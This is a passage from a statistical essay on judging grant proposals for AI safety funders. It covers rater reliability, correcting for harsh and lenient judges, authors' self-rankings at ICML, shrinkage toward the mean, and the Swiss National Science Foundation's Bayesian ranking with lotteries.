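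The staff's forecasts were reasonably well calibrated, in that events they called 60 per cent likely happened about 60 per cent of the time. They were weaker at telling which events would happen and which would not. From Prieto's figures, the correlation between forecasts and events was a little under 0.4. That is far higher than the 0.09 for strong NIH grants, but the two aren't comparable, because many of the forecasts were about things like hiring or renewing a grant, which are easier to predict than the worth of research. The forecasts also covered every cause the foundation supports, and staff usually scored their own predictions.

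### Choosing an outcome to measure

Any test of validity needs a stand-in for how much the research reduced the risk from AI.

Citations are easy to count, and experts can partly predict them. Bornmann studied about 100,000 biomedical papers that experts had recommended after publication. The experts agreed poorly with one another, but the papers they recommended were more likely than others to be among the most cited tenth in their field, especially those with the best ratings. At NeurIPS, however, reviewers' scores hardly predicted how often accepted papers were cited. The number of authors and their reputation also influence citations. If these also impress judges, ratings and citations can correlate even when neither reflects quality. A safety paper may also be cited because it helps people build more capable models.

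Adoption by AI developers is closer to what a safety funder wants, because a company that uses a monitoring method has decided it is worth the cost. But companies may prefer methods that are cheap or also improve their products, and they may keep what they use secret. Work on systems that don't exist yet, or on what governments should do, would look worthless by this measure.

Replication shows whether a finding is true, which matters to researchers who want to rely on it, but it does not show whether the finding is important. A panel could maximise the share of findings that replicate by choosing dull projects with predictable results.

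Records of later funding are easy to find, but they reflect the opinions of other judges, who may have seen the first decision. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus thinks Manifund's public grant played a significant role in winning money from other funders. If so, the original judgment partly caused the later funding, and counting that funding as independent confirmation would make the panel look better than it was.

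Experts can also judge finished work with hindsight. They can consider things that counts miss, but they may disagree as much as they did at the start. Dan Braun thanked people who had pursued ambitious safety research that had not worked out (*Dan Braun's Shortform*, May 2026). Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, replied that mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for the field because its researchers could have done something more useful. Yet interpretability was among the directions that alignment researchers found most exciting in the 2024 survey by Berg and colleagues. Shlegeris was glad that another group had tried its own ambitious approach, given what people knew at the time. Judges looking back should know whether they are scoring how the work turned out or whether it was worth trying.

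Researchers sometimes end up doing different work from what the panel judged. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* describes a team that received a grant to improve the statistics of clinical trials and switched to AI safety after GPT-4 came out. The team's later safety papers may show that the funder chose good people, but they don't show whether it judged the proposal well.

### How much a good panel could show

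All these measures are noisy, and noise in either the ratings or the outcomes lowers the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

R₁ is the panel's reliability and R₂ is the reliability of the outcome measure. The true correlation is what a study would find if the panel's ratings and the outcome measure were both free of error.

Suppose the foundation could get all thirty proposals carried out, and three new experts scored the finished work as reliably as the first panel scored the proposals, so R₁ and R₂ are both 0.43. The observed correlation would then be 0.43 if the true correlation were 1, and about 0.21 if it were 0.5. The foundation would need about 170 proposals, or six rounds, for a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.21.

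In practice, only the five winning projects get done. Range restriction then lowers the correlation from 0.21 to about 0.10, and detecting one that small takes about 800 winners, or 160 rounds. Even at the Long-Term Future Fund's pace in 2022 and early 2023, that would take more than three years of grants, with experts scoring every project both before and after it was done. With only the five projects from a single round, the observed correlation could easily fall anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.9, so a small funder that finds no link between its scores and its results has learned almost nothing about its judges.

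Researchers can also use the formula in reverse, dividing an observed correlation by √(R₁ × R₂) to estimate the true one. For the strong NIH grants, the observed correlation was 0.09. If the scores had a reliability of 0.2, as Forscher and colleagues found for three reviewers in a similarly strong pool, and citation counts had no error, the true correlation would be about 0.2. Noisy scores would then explain part of the weak result, but even the average score from a very large number of reviewers would account for only about 4 per cent of the variance in citations.

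The correction is risky with small samples. If the foundation observed a correlation of 0.21 but underestimated its panel's reliability as 0.05, the corrected figure would be 1.4, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If the same experts score the work before and after, or the later judges know the earlier scores, the errors will be correlated and will raise the observed correlation. New judges who have not seen the original scores avoid most of this problem, but they may be hard to find in a field with few qualified people.

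## Correcting for harsh and lenient judges

Harshness cancels out of a ranking when every judge scores every entry, but it can decide the winner when judges share only some of them. Suppose judge A scores entries X and Y, and judge B scores Y and Z:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 7 | 8 | – |
| Judge B | – | 5 | 6 |
| Raw average | 7 | 6.5 | 6 |
| Corrected average | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |

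X has the highest raw average. But judge A scored Y three points higher than judge B did, which suggests that A is more lenient. If we subtract 1.5 points from each of A's scores and add 1.5 to each of B's, their scores for Y match, and Z has the highest average.

The reversal depends entirely on the scores for Y. A may have missed a flaw in Y that B noticed, in which case A isn't lenient, and the correction penalises X for a mistake about Y. In the thirty-proposal example, the judge offsets had a variance of 1 and the remaining errors a variance of 4. The gap between two judges' scores for one entry then has a variance of 10, with 2 coming from their offsets and 8 from their errors. The best guess is therefore that only a fifth of the gap on Y, or 0.6 points, reflects a difference in severity.

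Correcting for the whole gap would therefore make the comparison of X with Z less accurate. The raw comparison has an error variance of 10, again 2 from offsets and 8 from errors. The correction removes the 2 but adds 8 from the errors in the two scores for Y, which raises the total to 16.

### Estimating the offsets

The simplest correction subtracts each judge's average from that judge's scores. *Calibration with confidence* (MacKay, Kenna and colleagues, 2017) points out that this fails when judges see entries of different quality. Suppose one judge accurately scores three strong entries 7, 8 and 9, while another accurately scores three weak ones 3, 4 and 5. After the subtraction, both sets become −1, 0 and 1, so the best weak entry ranks above the worst strong one.

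Assigning entries at random prevents this only on average. If each judge in the example scored five random entries, chance differences between the entries and the judge's own errors would give these averages a variance of (1 + 4) / 5 = 1, equal to the variance of the offsets. Standardising also divides each judge's scores by their standard deviation, so that all judges' scores have the same spread. This exaggerates small differences when a judge's entries were similar in quality.

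Least squares avoids the problem by comparing judges only on entries they share. The statistician R. A. Fisher developed this approach in 1940 for crop trials. It looks for the entry values and judge offsets that make the sum of these squares, taken over all the scores, as small as possible:

(score − entry value − judge offset)²

A computer can solve this directly, but it is also possible to do it by repeated averaging:

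1. Average each entry's scores to get a first estimate of its value.
2. Estimate each judge's offset as the average amount by which that judge's scores exceed the entry values.
3. Subtract the offsets from the scores, average again, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

In the example, A's offset starts at 0.75, rises to 1.13 and settles at 1.5. The final values and offsets reproduce all four scores exactly, but this would happen however noisy the scores were, because three entry values and one difference between judges can always fit four scores.

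MacKay and colleagues also take account of the judges' confidence. Each judge gives an uncertainty with each score, and thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the right score lies within that distance. The method multiplies each square in the sum by 1 / uncertainty², so a score with an uncertainty of one point counts four times as much as one with an uncertainty of two. This helps if judges know when their scores are less reliable. But it also gives extra influence to overconfident judges, and MacKay and colleagues suggest that confidence may need calibrating too.

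Judges can differ in how much of the scale they use as well as in harshness. On a ten-point scale, one may give only scores from 5 to 8 while another uses the full range. *Least Square Calibration for Peer Reviews* (Tan, Bei and colleagues, 2021) gives each judge a scoring function that turns the quality the judge perceives into a score. The method searches for the entry qualities and scoring functions that explain the scores with the smallest errors of perception. The organiser chooses what kinds of function to allow. Straight lines can represent harshness and a stretched or squeezed scale, while the loosest option assumes only that a judge gives higher scores to entries that seem better to them. Looser assumptions fit more kinds of judge but require estimating more from the same few scores.

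### Connecting the judges

These methods work only if shared entries link all the judges, directly or through other judges. Suppose judges A, B and C score fifteen entries, and D, E and F score fifteen others. If the first group of entries gets higher scores, the entries may be better or their judges may be more lenient, and which is true can't be determined from the scores. Adding two points to the offsets of A, B and C and subtracting two points from the values of their entries would fit the scores equally well.

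An organiser can fix this without extra reading by mixing the groups. Six judges can form twenty different trios. If the organiser uses every trio once and ten well-chosen trios a second time, each judge still reads fifteen entries, and every pair of judges shares six entries.

When specialists have to stay with their own half, the organiser can ask all six judges to score the same four entries, which adds two readings for each judge. These entries should range from weak to strong, and all the judges should be able to understand them. They could also come from an earlier round, so that judges can score them in advance. Four entries are only just enough, because with the variances in the example, the error in the estimated difference between the two groups' offsets would be as large as the true difference typically is.

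Correcting for stretched scales takes more overlap. Tan and colleagues prove that with straight-line scoring functions and no errors, their method recovers the entries' relative qualities perfectly if the judges are "doubly connected". To check this, an organiser starts with each judge as a separate group and merges any two groups that have at least two entries in common, because two points determine a line. If the merged judges cover all the entries, the design meets the condition. Otherwise, the organiser can have a judge from one group score two entries from another.

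A connected network can still be fragile. In the X, Y and Z example, adding a point to A's score for Y shifts the corrected gap between X and Z by a full point, although the scores for X and Z haven't changed. MacKay and colleagues derive a limit on how far the results can move when scores change, and this limit grows as the network gets closer to splitting in two.

### Shrinking the offsets

An estimated offset is an average of a few noisy differences, so it needs pulling toward zero. One way is to add a penalty to the sum that least squares minimises:

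penalty = (error variance / offset variance) × sum of squared offsets

In the example, the ratio is 4 / 1. The penalised fit gives A an offset of +0.3 and B −0.3, so X scores 6.7, Y 6.5 and Z 6.3. X stays first, but with a smaller lead. If the two variances are right, a penalised correction is on average at least as accurate as either no correction or a full one. NeurIPS based its 2013 calibration method on a version of this idea by John Platt and Chris Burges, which MacKay and colleagues cite. The full hierarchical model also applies this treatment to the entries' values.

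Whether full correction beats none depends on how many entries each judge scores. If every pair of entries has the same number of judges in common, the break-even point is about

1 + error variance / offset variance

which is five entries per judge in the example. Cortes and Lawrence's variance estimates for NeurIPS in 2014 put it between six and seven papers.

Conference reviewers often read fewer than that. Ding, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review*, put the typical load at one to six papers. They also quote John Langford, who chaired the 2012 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and found that normalising reviewers' scores was generally "significantly harmful". In the quoted remark, Langford does not say which methods ICML tried, but unshrunk corrections based on so few papers would probably do harm.

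Ding and colleagues suggest using judges' records from other events, which would suit a field where the same few people sit on many panels. But a correction can reveal who wrote a review. If a proposal wins with mediocre published scores, and outsiders know that one judge is harsh, they can guess that this judge scored it. Ding and colleagues study ways of hiding this by adding randomness to decisions, though that sometimes means choosing the worse paper. For a small funder, keeping the raw scores private would be easier.

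### Simulations and real panels

Correcting for harsh and lenient judges works much better than plain averaging in simulations. MacKay and colleagues simulated 15 assessors scoring 3,000 items out of 100. With two assessors per item, plain averages missed the true values by about 10 points. Averaging needed more than six assessors per item to cut the error to 6 points, while correction by least squares needed only two or three. Using the assessors' stated confidence cut the error by about one more point.

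Tan and colleagues simulated a conference with 1,000 papers and 1,000 reviewers, each of whom read about five papers and scored them on their own linear scale. Averaging the raw scores identified 39 per cent of the best tenth of papers, while least square calibration identified 80 per cent.

Both simulations make correction much easier than it would be with a real panel. MacKay's assessors each scored at least 400 items, their harshness varied as much as the quality of the items, and their stated confidence was always accurate. Tan's reviewers used very different scales but had nearly the same opinions. If they had all used the same scale, their single-rater reliability would have been 0.85, compared with the usual 0.2 to 0.3 among real reviewers.

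Tan and colleagues also tried their method on homework that University of Hamburg students had graded for one another, using the teaching assistants' average grades as the correct ones. Averaging the students' grades identified 80.9 per cent of the better half of submissions for one assignment. The linear version of least square calibration identified 82.2 per cent, and the three other correction methods did slightly worse than averaging.

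The most relevant real case is a university's internal grant competition, in which 11 assessors scored 43 proposals, with two assessors per proposal. MacKay and colleagues altered the data to protect confidentiality but kept its statistical properties. The panel funded the ten proposals with the highest average scores. Using least squares would have replaced four of the ten, and also accounting for confidence would have replaced five.

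Nobody knows which list was best. MacKay and colleagues compared how well the three models explained the scores, penalising the more complicated ones, and plain averaging came out slightly ahead. They drew no firm conclusion because the result changed with their starting assumptions. An F-test on the errors they report favours correction, since differences as large as those between these assessors would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. But chance probably accounts for at least a quarter of the variance of the estimated offsets, so the full correction goes too far. MacKay and colleagues considered only the top three proposals reasonably sure of a place in the top ten, even after correction.

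An organiser in this position could rank the proposals with and without a shrunk correction. Proposals that win in both rankings are fairly safe choices, and those that change position are good candidates for another reading.

### Scores or rankings

Another way to handle differing scales is to ignore the scores and use only each judge's ranking of the entries. In the first example, A prefers Y to X and B prefers Z to Y, so the order is Z, Y, X, the same as after the full correction. This removes the effect of harshness, but not of judges' errors. The rankings also don't show that each preference was by a single point, a gap that a judge's errors could easily produce.

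Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that judges' scores can contain useful information beyond their order even when the judges' scales are distorted in unknown ways, contrary to what many researchers have assumed. In their simplest case there are two entries and two judges, and each judge scores one entry, chosen at random. A judge's scale can be anything, as long as that judge would give a better entry a higher score. Neither judge compares the two entries, so a method that uses only rankings has to guess which is better and is right half the time.

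Always choosing the entry with the higher score isn't reliably better. If one judge's scores are always above the other's, this rule simply picks whichever entry the lenient judge received. Wang and Shah show that no fixed rule can beat guessing for every possible pair of scales. But a rule with some randomness can. It chooses the higher-scoring entry with probability

(1 + w) / 2, where w = gap / (1 + gap)

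and the gap is the difference between the two scores. Suppose entry P deserves a 6 and Q a 5, and one judge is accurate while the other adds three points. If the lenient judge gets P, the scores are 9 and 5, and the rule picks P 90 per cent of the time. If the lenient judge gets Q, the scores are 6 and 8, and the rule picks P only 17 per cent of the time. On average it picks the better entry 53 per cent of the time.

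This works because, if P is better than Q, the difference in quality widens P's lead when P gets the lenient judge and narrows P's deficit when Q does. A larger gap is therefore more likely to favor the better entry, and the rule picks the higher scorer more often when the gap is larger. The same reasoning holds for any two increasing scales, and Wang and Shah extend it to noisy scores and to ranking many entries.

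The gain is small, and if both judges were accurate, the random rule would pick P only 75 per cent of the time, while choosing the higher score would always be right. Few prize committees would want to pick a winner partly by chance anyway. The result matters more as a reason to collect scores rather than rankings, since an organiser can turn scores into rankings later but can't do the reverse.

*From Authors to Reviewers* (Wang and Shi, 2025) combines rankings with scores. It builds an overall order from each reviewer's ranking of the papers they read, adjusts the average scores to fit that order, and takes the midpoint between the raw and adjusted averages. In a simulated conference, this cut the typical error from 0.85 to 0.75 points when reviewers were biased, but raised it from 0.59 to 0.61 when they were not. Some events use pairwise judging, which drops scores entirely and asks judges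 only to compare entries two at a time.

### Authors' rankings of their own papers

Authors know their own work well, but few would admit that a paper is bad. Under the Isotonic Mechanism, which the statistician Weijie Su proposed in 2021, authors with several submissions rank them instead. The mechanism then replaces the reviewers' average scores with the closest scores that fit the author's order. Suppose four papers average 8, 7, 4 and 3, and their author ranks the third above the second. The 7 and the 4 contradict the ranking, so both become 5.5, and the adjusted scores are 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3. If several co-authors send in rankings, a paper gets the average of its adjusted scores.

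*The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected rankings of 2,592 submissions from 1,342 authors, who knew the rankings would not affect decisions. To test the mechanism, Su and colleagues adjusted one reviewer's score for each paper and compared the result with the average of the paper's other scores. The adjustment cut the average squared difference by 23 per cent.

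The reduction in error is weaker evidence of authors' insight than it seems, because random rankings would also have reduced it. A random ranking of two papers contradicts their scores half the time, and the mechanism then replaces both scores with their average, which cancels some of the noise. If single-rater reliability is 0.25, random rankings of two papers would cut the squared error by about 17 per cent, and perfect rankings by only about 20 per cent. Repeating the test with shuffled rankings would show how much the authors' knowledge adds. It probably adds only a little. Reviewers gave authors' top-ranked papers an average score of 4.80 and their bottom-ranked papers 4.50, and for 42 per cent of authors the bottom paper scored at least as well as the top one.

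Citations are a more independent test. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) tracked citations to 1,527 of the papers for 16 months. It compared each author's top and bottom papers, first using the author's own ranking and then using reviewers' final scores.

| Average citations | Top paper | Bottom paper |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, by author's ranking | 27.4 | 13.8 |
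| Accepted, by reviewers' scores | 25.6 | 17.6 |
| Rejected, by author's ranking | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Rejected, by reviewers' scores | 10.0 | 9.2 |

In both groups, authors' rankings tracked citations better than reviewers' scores did. Among accepted papers, a single paper with 979 citations could account for the difference. Its authors ranked it first among their submissions, but reviewers scored it below the others. Apart from such extremes, the two methods did equally well. With either method, a quarter of the top papers had at least 21 citations, and a quarter of the bottom papers had at least 15.

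The result for rejected papers is firmer because it does not depend on one outlier. The authors may have created part of their advantage there themselves, since people are likely to spend more effort promoting and improving the papers they believe in. Su and colleagues found that the overall pattern held after they allowed for self-citations and for how early a paper had appeared online, but these adjustments don't account for every kind of promotion.

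### From experiment to policy

ICML began using the rankings in 2026, though not to set scores directly. According to Su and Su's *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, the conference calculates how far the mechanism would move each paper's score and sorts papers into a few groups by the size of the change. Area chairs see a paper's group but not whether its authors rated it higher or lower than the reviewers did. They can reread the reviews or recruit another reviewer. Taking part is optional, and an author who ranks all their papers equally triggers no flag.

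This caution is sensible, because authors might not rank honestly if the adjusted scores decided acceptance. The proof that honest ranking is an author's best strategy assumes that each extra point is worth at least as much to the author as the last. A false ranking tends to average scores together, and such an author would rather have one high score and one low one than two in the middle. But an author who mainly wants to get papers accepted may prefer two middling scores. Suppose two papers have scores of 8 and 5, and the cutoff is 6. If the author ranks them honestly, only one is accepted. If the author ranks the weaker paper first, both scores become 6.5 and both papers are accepted.

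Authors may also favour papers by a student who is looking for a job, or papers on which they are first author. In the 2023 survey, only 59 per cent said they would probably give the same ranking if it counted. Wang and Shi add that conferences repeat every year, so authors can learn which rankings work to their advantage.

*Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism* (Wen, Su and colleagues, 2026) shows that a weaker assumption is enough when authors are asked only to nominate their best paper for an award. They do best by answering honestly as long as a higher score never makes them worse off. A safety funder that receives several proposals from one organisation could likewise ask the organisation which one it considers strongest. If the funder has a fixed cutoff, though, the organisation might name a borderline proposal instead, expecting its strongest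 to be funded anyway.

The other main objection is that the mechanism helps authors with many papers more, and doesn't help a sole author with only one submission. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rejoinder*, reply that 77 per cent of papers at ICML 2023 had at least one author with multiple submissions, even though only 24 per cent of authors had more than one. They also tried splitting long lists by topic and adjusting each part separately, which made the gains more even and still cut the squared difference by about 21 per cent. In May 2026 they were running a randomised experiment at ICML to measure the effect of list length, and expected to report the results later that year.

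Hackathon teams and individual grant applicants usually submit one entry each, so the mechanism can't help them. Their judges would gain more from scoring enough of the same entries to estimate how harsh or lenient each judge is.

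## Pulling averages of few ratings toward the mean

Ratings still contain error after correcting for harsh and lenient judges. This error is largest in averages of only a few ratings. Items at the top of a ranking also tend to be overrated, because most of them got there through both quality and lucky ratings.

### Why winners disappoint

In the thirty-proposal example, the foundation funds the five proposals with the highest three-judge averages. If the overall mean is 5, those five will typically average about 7.2, but three new judges would give the same five only about 5.9. The foundation chose these proposals partly because the first judges' errors favoured them, and the new judges will make different errors. A funder that asks experts to re-score its grants a year later should expect a fall of about this size even if nothing has gone wrong.

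Economists call this the winner's curse. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell described it among oil companies bidding for drilling rights, where the winner tends to be the company that most overestimated the oil. The same thing happens without rival bidders when someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

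Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: “The Optimizer’s Curse”*, give figures for a choice among three options, where each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average. If each option is one unit better than the next, the decision maker picks the best one 73 per cent of the time, and the highest estimate is still 0.54 too high on average. Their original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error. The average overestimate grows with the number of options, and would be about two standard deviations for thirty equally good ones.

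The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that picking the highest estimate can be the right decision even though the estimate is too optimistic. That is true of the foundation, where three judges read every proposal. But if some proposals have three ratings and others have nine, the raw averages also become a worse guide to which proposal is best.

### The shrinkage formula

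The remedy is to move each average toward the overall mean, and to move it further when it rests on fewer ratings. Let V be the variance of the shared values and E the error variance of a single rating. An average of n ratings then has an error variance of E / n. Suppose we keep a fraction w of each item's distance from the overall mean. A small w removes more luck but also removes more of the real differences, so the expected squared error has two parts:

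(1 − w)² × V + w² × E / n

The first part is the real difference lost and the second is the luck left in. The total is smallest when

w = V / (V + E / n) = n / (n + k), where k = E / V

This gives the shrinkage estimate:

shrunken average = overall mean + [n / (n + k)] × (item average − overall mean)

The fraction n / (n + k) equals the panel reliability R from the Spearman–Brown formula, where k is 1 / r − 1. If r is 0.2, k is 4, and an average of three ratings keeps 43 per cent of its distance from the mean. Adding k imaginary ratings to each item, all equal to the overall mean, and then taking the average gives the same result.

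For the foundation, shrinking the average of three judges' ratings toward the mean cuts the expected squared error from 1.33 to 0.57. Guessing 5 for every proposal would give an error of 1.00, so the raw averages estimate what a proposal deserves less accurately than that guess does, although they are still useful for ranking proposals.

If each proposal had its own judges, their offsets would count as error again, and k would rise to 5.

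### Two research areas change places

The survey by O'Brien and colleagues, in which AI safety experts rated research areas from 1 to 5, shows what this does to a real ranking. Forecasting which abilities will emerge in larger models had an average importance of 5.00 from three raters. Monitoring AI agents had 4.67 from nine. Take an overall mean of 4.0 and a k of 4 for illustration:

- Forecasting: 4.0 + 3/7 × 1.00 = 4.43
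- Monitoring: 4.0 + 9/13 × 0.67 = 4.46

The order reverses, but only narrowly, so it matters whether these values are realistic. The 76 areas in the published table have an average importance of 3.82, and using this as the mean instead of 4.0 widens monitoring's lead.

The value of k is less certain. The rough reliability of 0.2 estimated earlier for this survey gives a k of 4, and if individual ratings had a variance of 0.7 instead of 1, k would be about 2.3. Pooling the 15 published variances gives a k of about 8, which is probably too high because O'Brien and colleagues chose ten of those areas for having the most disagreement. With the mean at 3.82, monitoring ranks higher whenever k is above 2.2, so the ranking still reverses at all of these values, though the two areas are almost tied when k is 2.3.

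| Research area | Raters | Raw importance | Shrunken, k = 4 | Shrunken, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting emerging abilities | 3 | 5.00 | 4.33 | 4.14 |
| Securing access to AI systems | 4 | 4.75 | 4.29 | 4.13 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 9 | 4.67 | 4.41 | 4.27 |
| Security of systems with many AI agents | 7 | 4.57 | 4.30 | 4.17 |
| Detecting hidden capabilities | 16 | 4.38 | 4.26 | 4.19 |

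Pulling the averages toward the mean moves monitoring from joint fifth for importance to first among all 76 areas. But this is weak evidence that monitoring is more important than forecasting, since the chance that it is, with k at 4, is only about 57 per cent. A funder choosing between the two would learn more from asking a few more people about forecasting than from either ranking.

Shrinkage does not fix every problem with the survey. The formula assumes that the errors in different averages are independent, but the same few people often rated several related areas, and some probably favored their own field.

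### Estimating k from the ratings

An organiser seldom knows the overall mean or k in advance, but can estimate both from the ratings being shrunk. This is called empirical Bayes. The calculation that gives r also gives E and V.

The idea is older than the name. In the 1920s the psychologist Truman Kelley recommended estimating a student's true ability by pulling the test score toward the group's mean, using the test's reliability as the multiplier. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein proved something much more surprising. If the errors are bell-shaped and of known size, shrinking three or more averages toward a fixed point gives a smaller expected total squared error than leaving them alone, whatever the true values are. Shrinking toward the averages' own mean takes at least four. In that version the multiplier is

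1 − (number of items − 3) × error variance of an average / sum of squared distances from the mean

If the foundation's thirty averages had a variance of exactly 2.33, the multiplier would be 0.47, close to the ideal 0.43.

Bradley Efron and Carl Morris made the result famous in the 1970s by using the batting averages of 18 baseball players after 45 turns at bat to predict how each would do over the rest of the season. Averages pulled toward the group mean had less than a third of the total squared error of the raw averages. The guarantee applies only to the total error, so the estimate for an individual player can get worse.

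The guarantee that shrinkage improves estimates also holds only on average over many possible datasets. *Confidently Comparing Estimates with the c-value* (2021) presents a way to judge how confident one can be that shrinkage has improved the estimates in a particular dataset, with school reading scores as one example. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), Mudd and colleagues tested a newer method in simulations and on real data at Meta. The method removed more bias than existing ones, even when the data substantially violated its assumptions. This is encouraging, but Meta has far more data than a grant panel.

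With few items, k is very hard to estimate. For thirty proposals and three judges, the 95 per cent interval for r ran from about zero to 0.45, which puts k between 1.2 and infinity. An infinite k replaces every average with the overall mean, so all the proposals tie. With ten proposals and a true r of 0.2, the estimate of k would be infinite in about one round in five.

If the foundation used earlier rounds to pool the variances from five rounds of ten proposals, the chance of an infinite k would fall to about 2 per cent. A new funder could start with a k of 4, based on the single-rater reliability of about 0.2 common in grant review. The value need not be exact. If the true k is 4, using 2 or 8 raises the expected squared error from 0.57 to about 0.63, which is still less than half the error of the raw averages.

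A k estimated from past rounds can be wrong if the pool has changed. In the earlier shortlist example, the variance of the shared values was only 0.25, so k is 16 and a three-judge average should keep just 16 per cent of its distance from the mean. A funder that used the k from its open round would greatly overestimate the differences between finalists.

### The Swiss model

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) has put these ideas into practice. Its panel members can't vote on proposals where they have a conflict of interest. If a harsh member can't vote, the proposal's average goes up even though the proposal is no better. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that splits scores into the same parts as in the thirty-proposal example. The paper calls the shared value a proposal effect and the judge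 offset an assessor effect, and the model shrinks both.

Instead of settling on one value of k, the method gives each source of variation a range of possible sizes. A computer then draws thousands of sets of proposal effects that are consistent with the scores and ranks the proposals in each set. A proposal's expected rank is its average position across these draws, which is the same as

expected rank = 1 + the sum, over all other proposals, of the chance that each one is better

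Suppose A has an 80 per cent chance of being better than B and a 90 per cent chance of being better than C, while B has a 60 per cent chance of being better than C. The expected ranks are 1.3 for A, 2.2 for B and 2.5 for C. B and C have similar expected ranks because the scores give little evidence about which of them is better.

The draws also give each proposal a credible interval, a range that contains its true rank with a stated probability. SNSF uses 50 per cent intervals. If there is money for seven proposals, the provisional funding line is the expected rank of the seventh. SNSF funds proposals whose intervals lie wholly above the line and rejects those wholly below it. The scores cannot separate the proposals whose intervals cross the line, so SNSF chooses among them by lottery. Heyard and colleagues call the 50 per cent level a political choice that keeps these groups small. A 95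 per cent interval would put many more proposals into the lottery.

They tried the model on fellowship applications from February 2020. Five panels of 14 to 29 members scored 79 middling applications, after setting aside the clearest cases.

| Panel | Members | Reliability | Applications discussed | Places | Outcome under the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 14 | 0.33 | 11 | 4 | No lottery |
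| Social sciences | 14 | 0.40 | 18 | 7 | No lottery |
| Biology | 26 | 0.50 | 18 | 8 | No lottery |
| Medicine | 17 | 0.43 | 14 | 7 | 5 funded, 4 drawing lots for 2 places |
| Science and engineering | 29 | 0.31 | 18 | 6 | 4 funded, 4 drawing lots for 2 places |

The reliabilities of 0.31 to 0.50 must be for a single assessor. If 0.31 were the reliability of the average of 29 members, their individual scores would have to vary more than a six-point scale allows. The Spearman–Brown formula gives reliabilities of 0.87 to 0.96 for the panel averages. These figures overstate how well a second panel would agree with the first, because members of a panel relied on the same two referees and took part in the same discussion. The shared discussion may also be why single-rater reliability is higher than the usual 0.2, even among applications of similar quality.

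Nobody knows the true order of these applications, so Heyard and colleagues also simulated panels of ten assessors scoring 50 proposals, with up to a fifth of the scores missing. Ranking by simple averages put a typical proposal about 2.1 places from its true rank, compared with 1.9 for the basic model (mean squared errors of 4.31 and 3.72). Nine of the ten simulated assessors were far more consistent than real reviewers, so the gain on a real panel could be quite different.

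The SNSF decided in 2022 to use the method in most of its funding schemes. The consultancy CultureBase's *Evaluation of the Unified Evaluation Procedure and standardised CV format* (2024) compared the resulting decisions with those that simple averages would have produced. The method moved only about one proposal in 400 from funding to rejection or the reverse. Its main effect was to send more proposals to a lottery, 8.2 per cent compared with the 1.3 per cent that would have tied at the funding line under simple averages.

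The order changed little because SNSF collects about 13 votes per proposal, so chance affects each average less. The model also estimated which decisions were too close to call, but it made the process harder to follow. Only 62 per cent of panel members said they understood the Bayesian ranking well or reasonably well, compared with 96 per cent for the referees' assessments.

A small panel would get a very different result. By a rough calculation, the foundation with three judges, thirty proposals and five grants would fund only one or two proposals outright and draw lots among about a dozen others for the remaining grants.

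### The same method with three experts

*Assessing the potential of a Bayesian ranking* (Heyard, Pina and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 1,006 proposals for European research training networks. Three experts scored each proposal out of 100 and then met to agree on a score. Most experts had read only a handful of proposals, so the study used a simpler assessor effect that pulls every expert's estimated harshness toward zero.

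The model would have funded only 20 of the 70 proposals that the meetings put on the main funding list. It would have sent 16 to a lottery and rejected 34. Heyard, Pina and colleagues conclude that the individual scores are not useful for predicting the final outcome, and suggest using them only to remove the weakest proposals before a meeting.

This doesn't show that the meetings made better choices, because a second set of meetings might have disagreed with the first, as separate panels did in the Finnish and NIH experiments. But some of the changes were clearly improvements. One proposal with scores of 91, 86 and 92 got only 55 after somebody at the meeting noticed that supporting documents were missing, which no adjustment to the three scores could have revealed.

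The model is probably also too confident, a weakness that may have been avoidable. It assumes that the remaining error has a standard deviation of at most 3 points out of 100, yet the experts' scores for one proposal were 58, 85 and 92. To fit such scores, the model has to attribute most of the disagreement to differences in harshness, which it estimates from very few proposals per expert. Overconfidence would help explain why no panel had more than 11 per cent of its proposals in the lottery, and why many of the agreed scores fell outside the model's 95 per cent intervals.

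### When shrinking changes nothing, and when it is unfair

If every item has the same number of ratings, shrinking all the averages toward one mean changes neither their order nor any ties. Pearce and Erosheva (2023), in *Modeling Preferences*, propose breaking ties with a model that combines scores with rankings. A panel could ask each judge to score every item and also rank a few favourites, slightly more than the number it can fund. This adds information about the top of the list without much extra work.

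Shrinkage still matters when every proposal has the same number of ratings if the funder has a minimum standard. Suppose the foundation wants to fund only proposals that a large group of experts would rate at least 7. A three-judge average of 8 shrinks to 6.3, which is too low. A proposal would need a three-judge average of about 9.7 to reach 7 after shrinkage.

Some organisers may want to shrink averages toward group means instead, because some kinds of applicant tend to do better than others. Suppose established laboratories average 6 and newcomers average 4, and one applicant from each group averages 7 across three judges. If shrinkage keeps 43 per cent of each applicant's distance from its group's mean, the laboratory ends up with 6.4 and the newcomer with 5.3. The newcomer would need an average of 9.7 from the judges to end up with 6.4 as well.

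If the two groups really differ this much in quality, pulling each average toward its group's mean makes the estimates more accurate on average. But it lowers the estimate for an unusually good newcomer because other newcomers are weaker. And if the groups differ partly because judges are impressed by famous names, that prejudice affects the estimate twice, first through the scores and again through the group mean. A funder that wants to find unknown talent has good reason to use one mean for everyone, even if the estimates are somewhat less accurate on average.

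### A rare outstanding project

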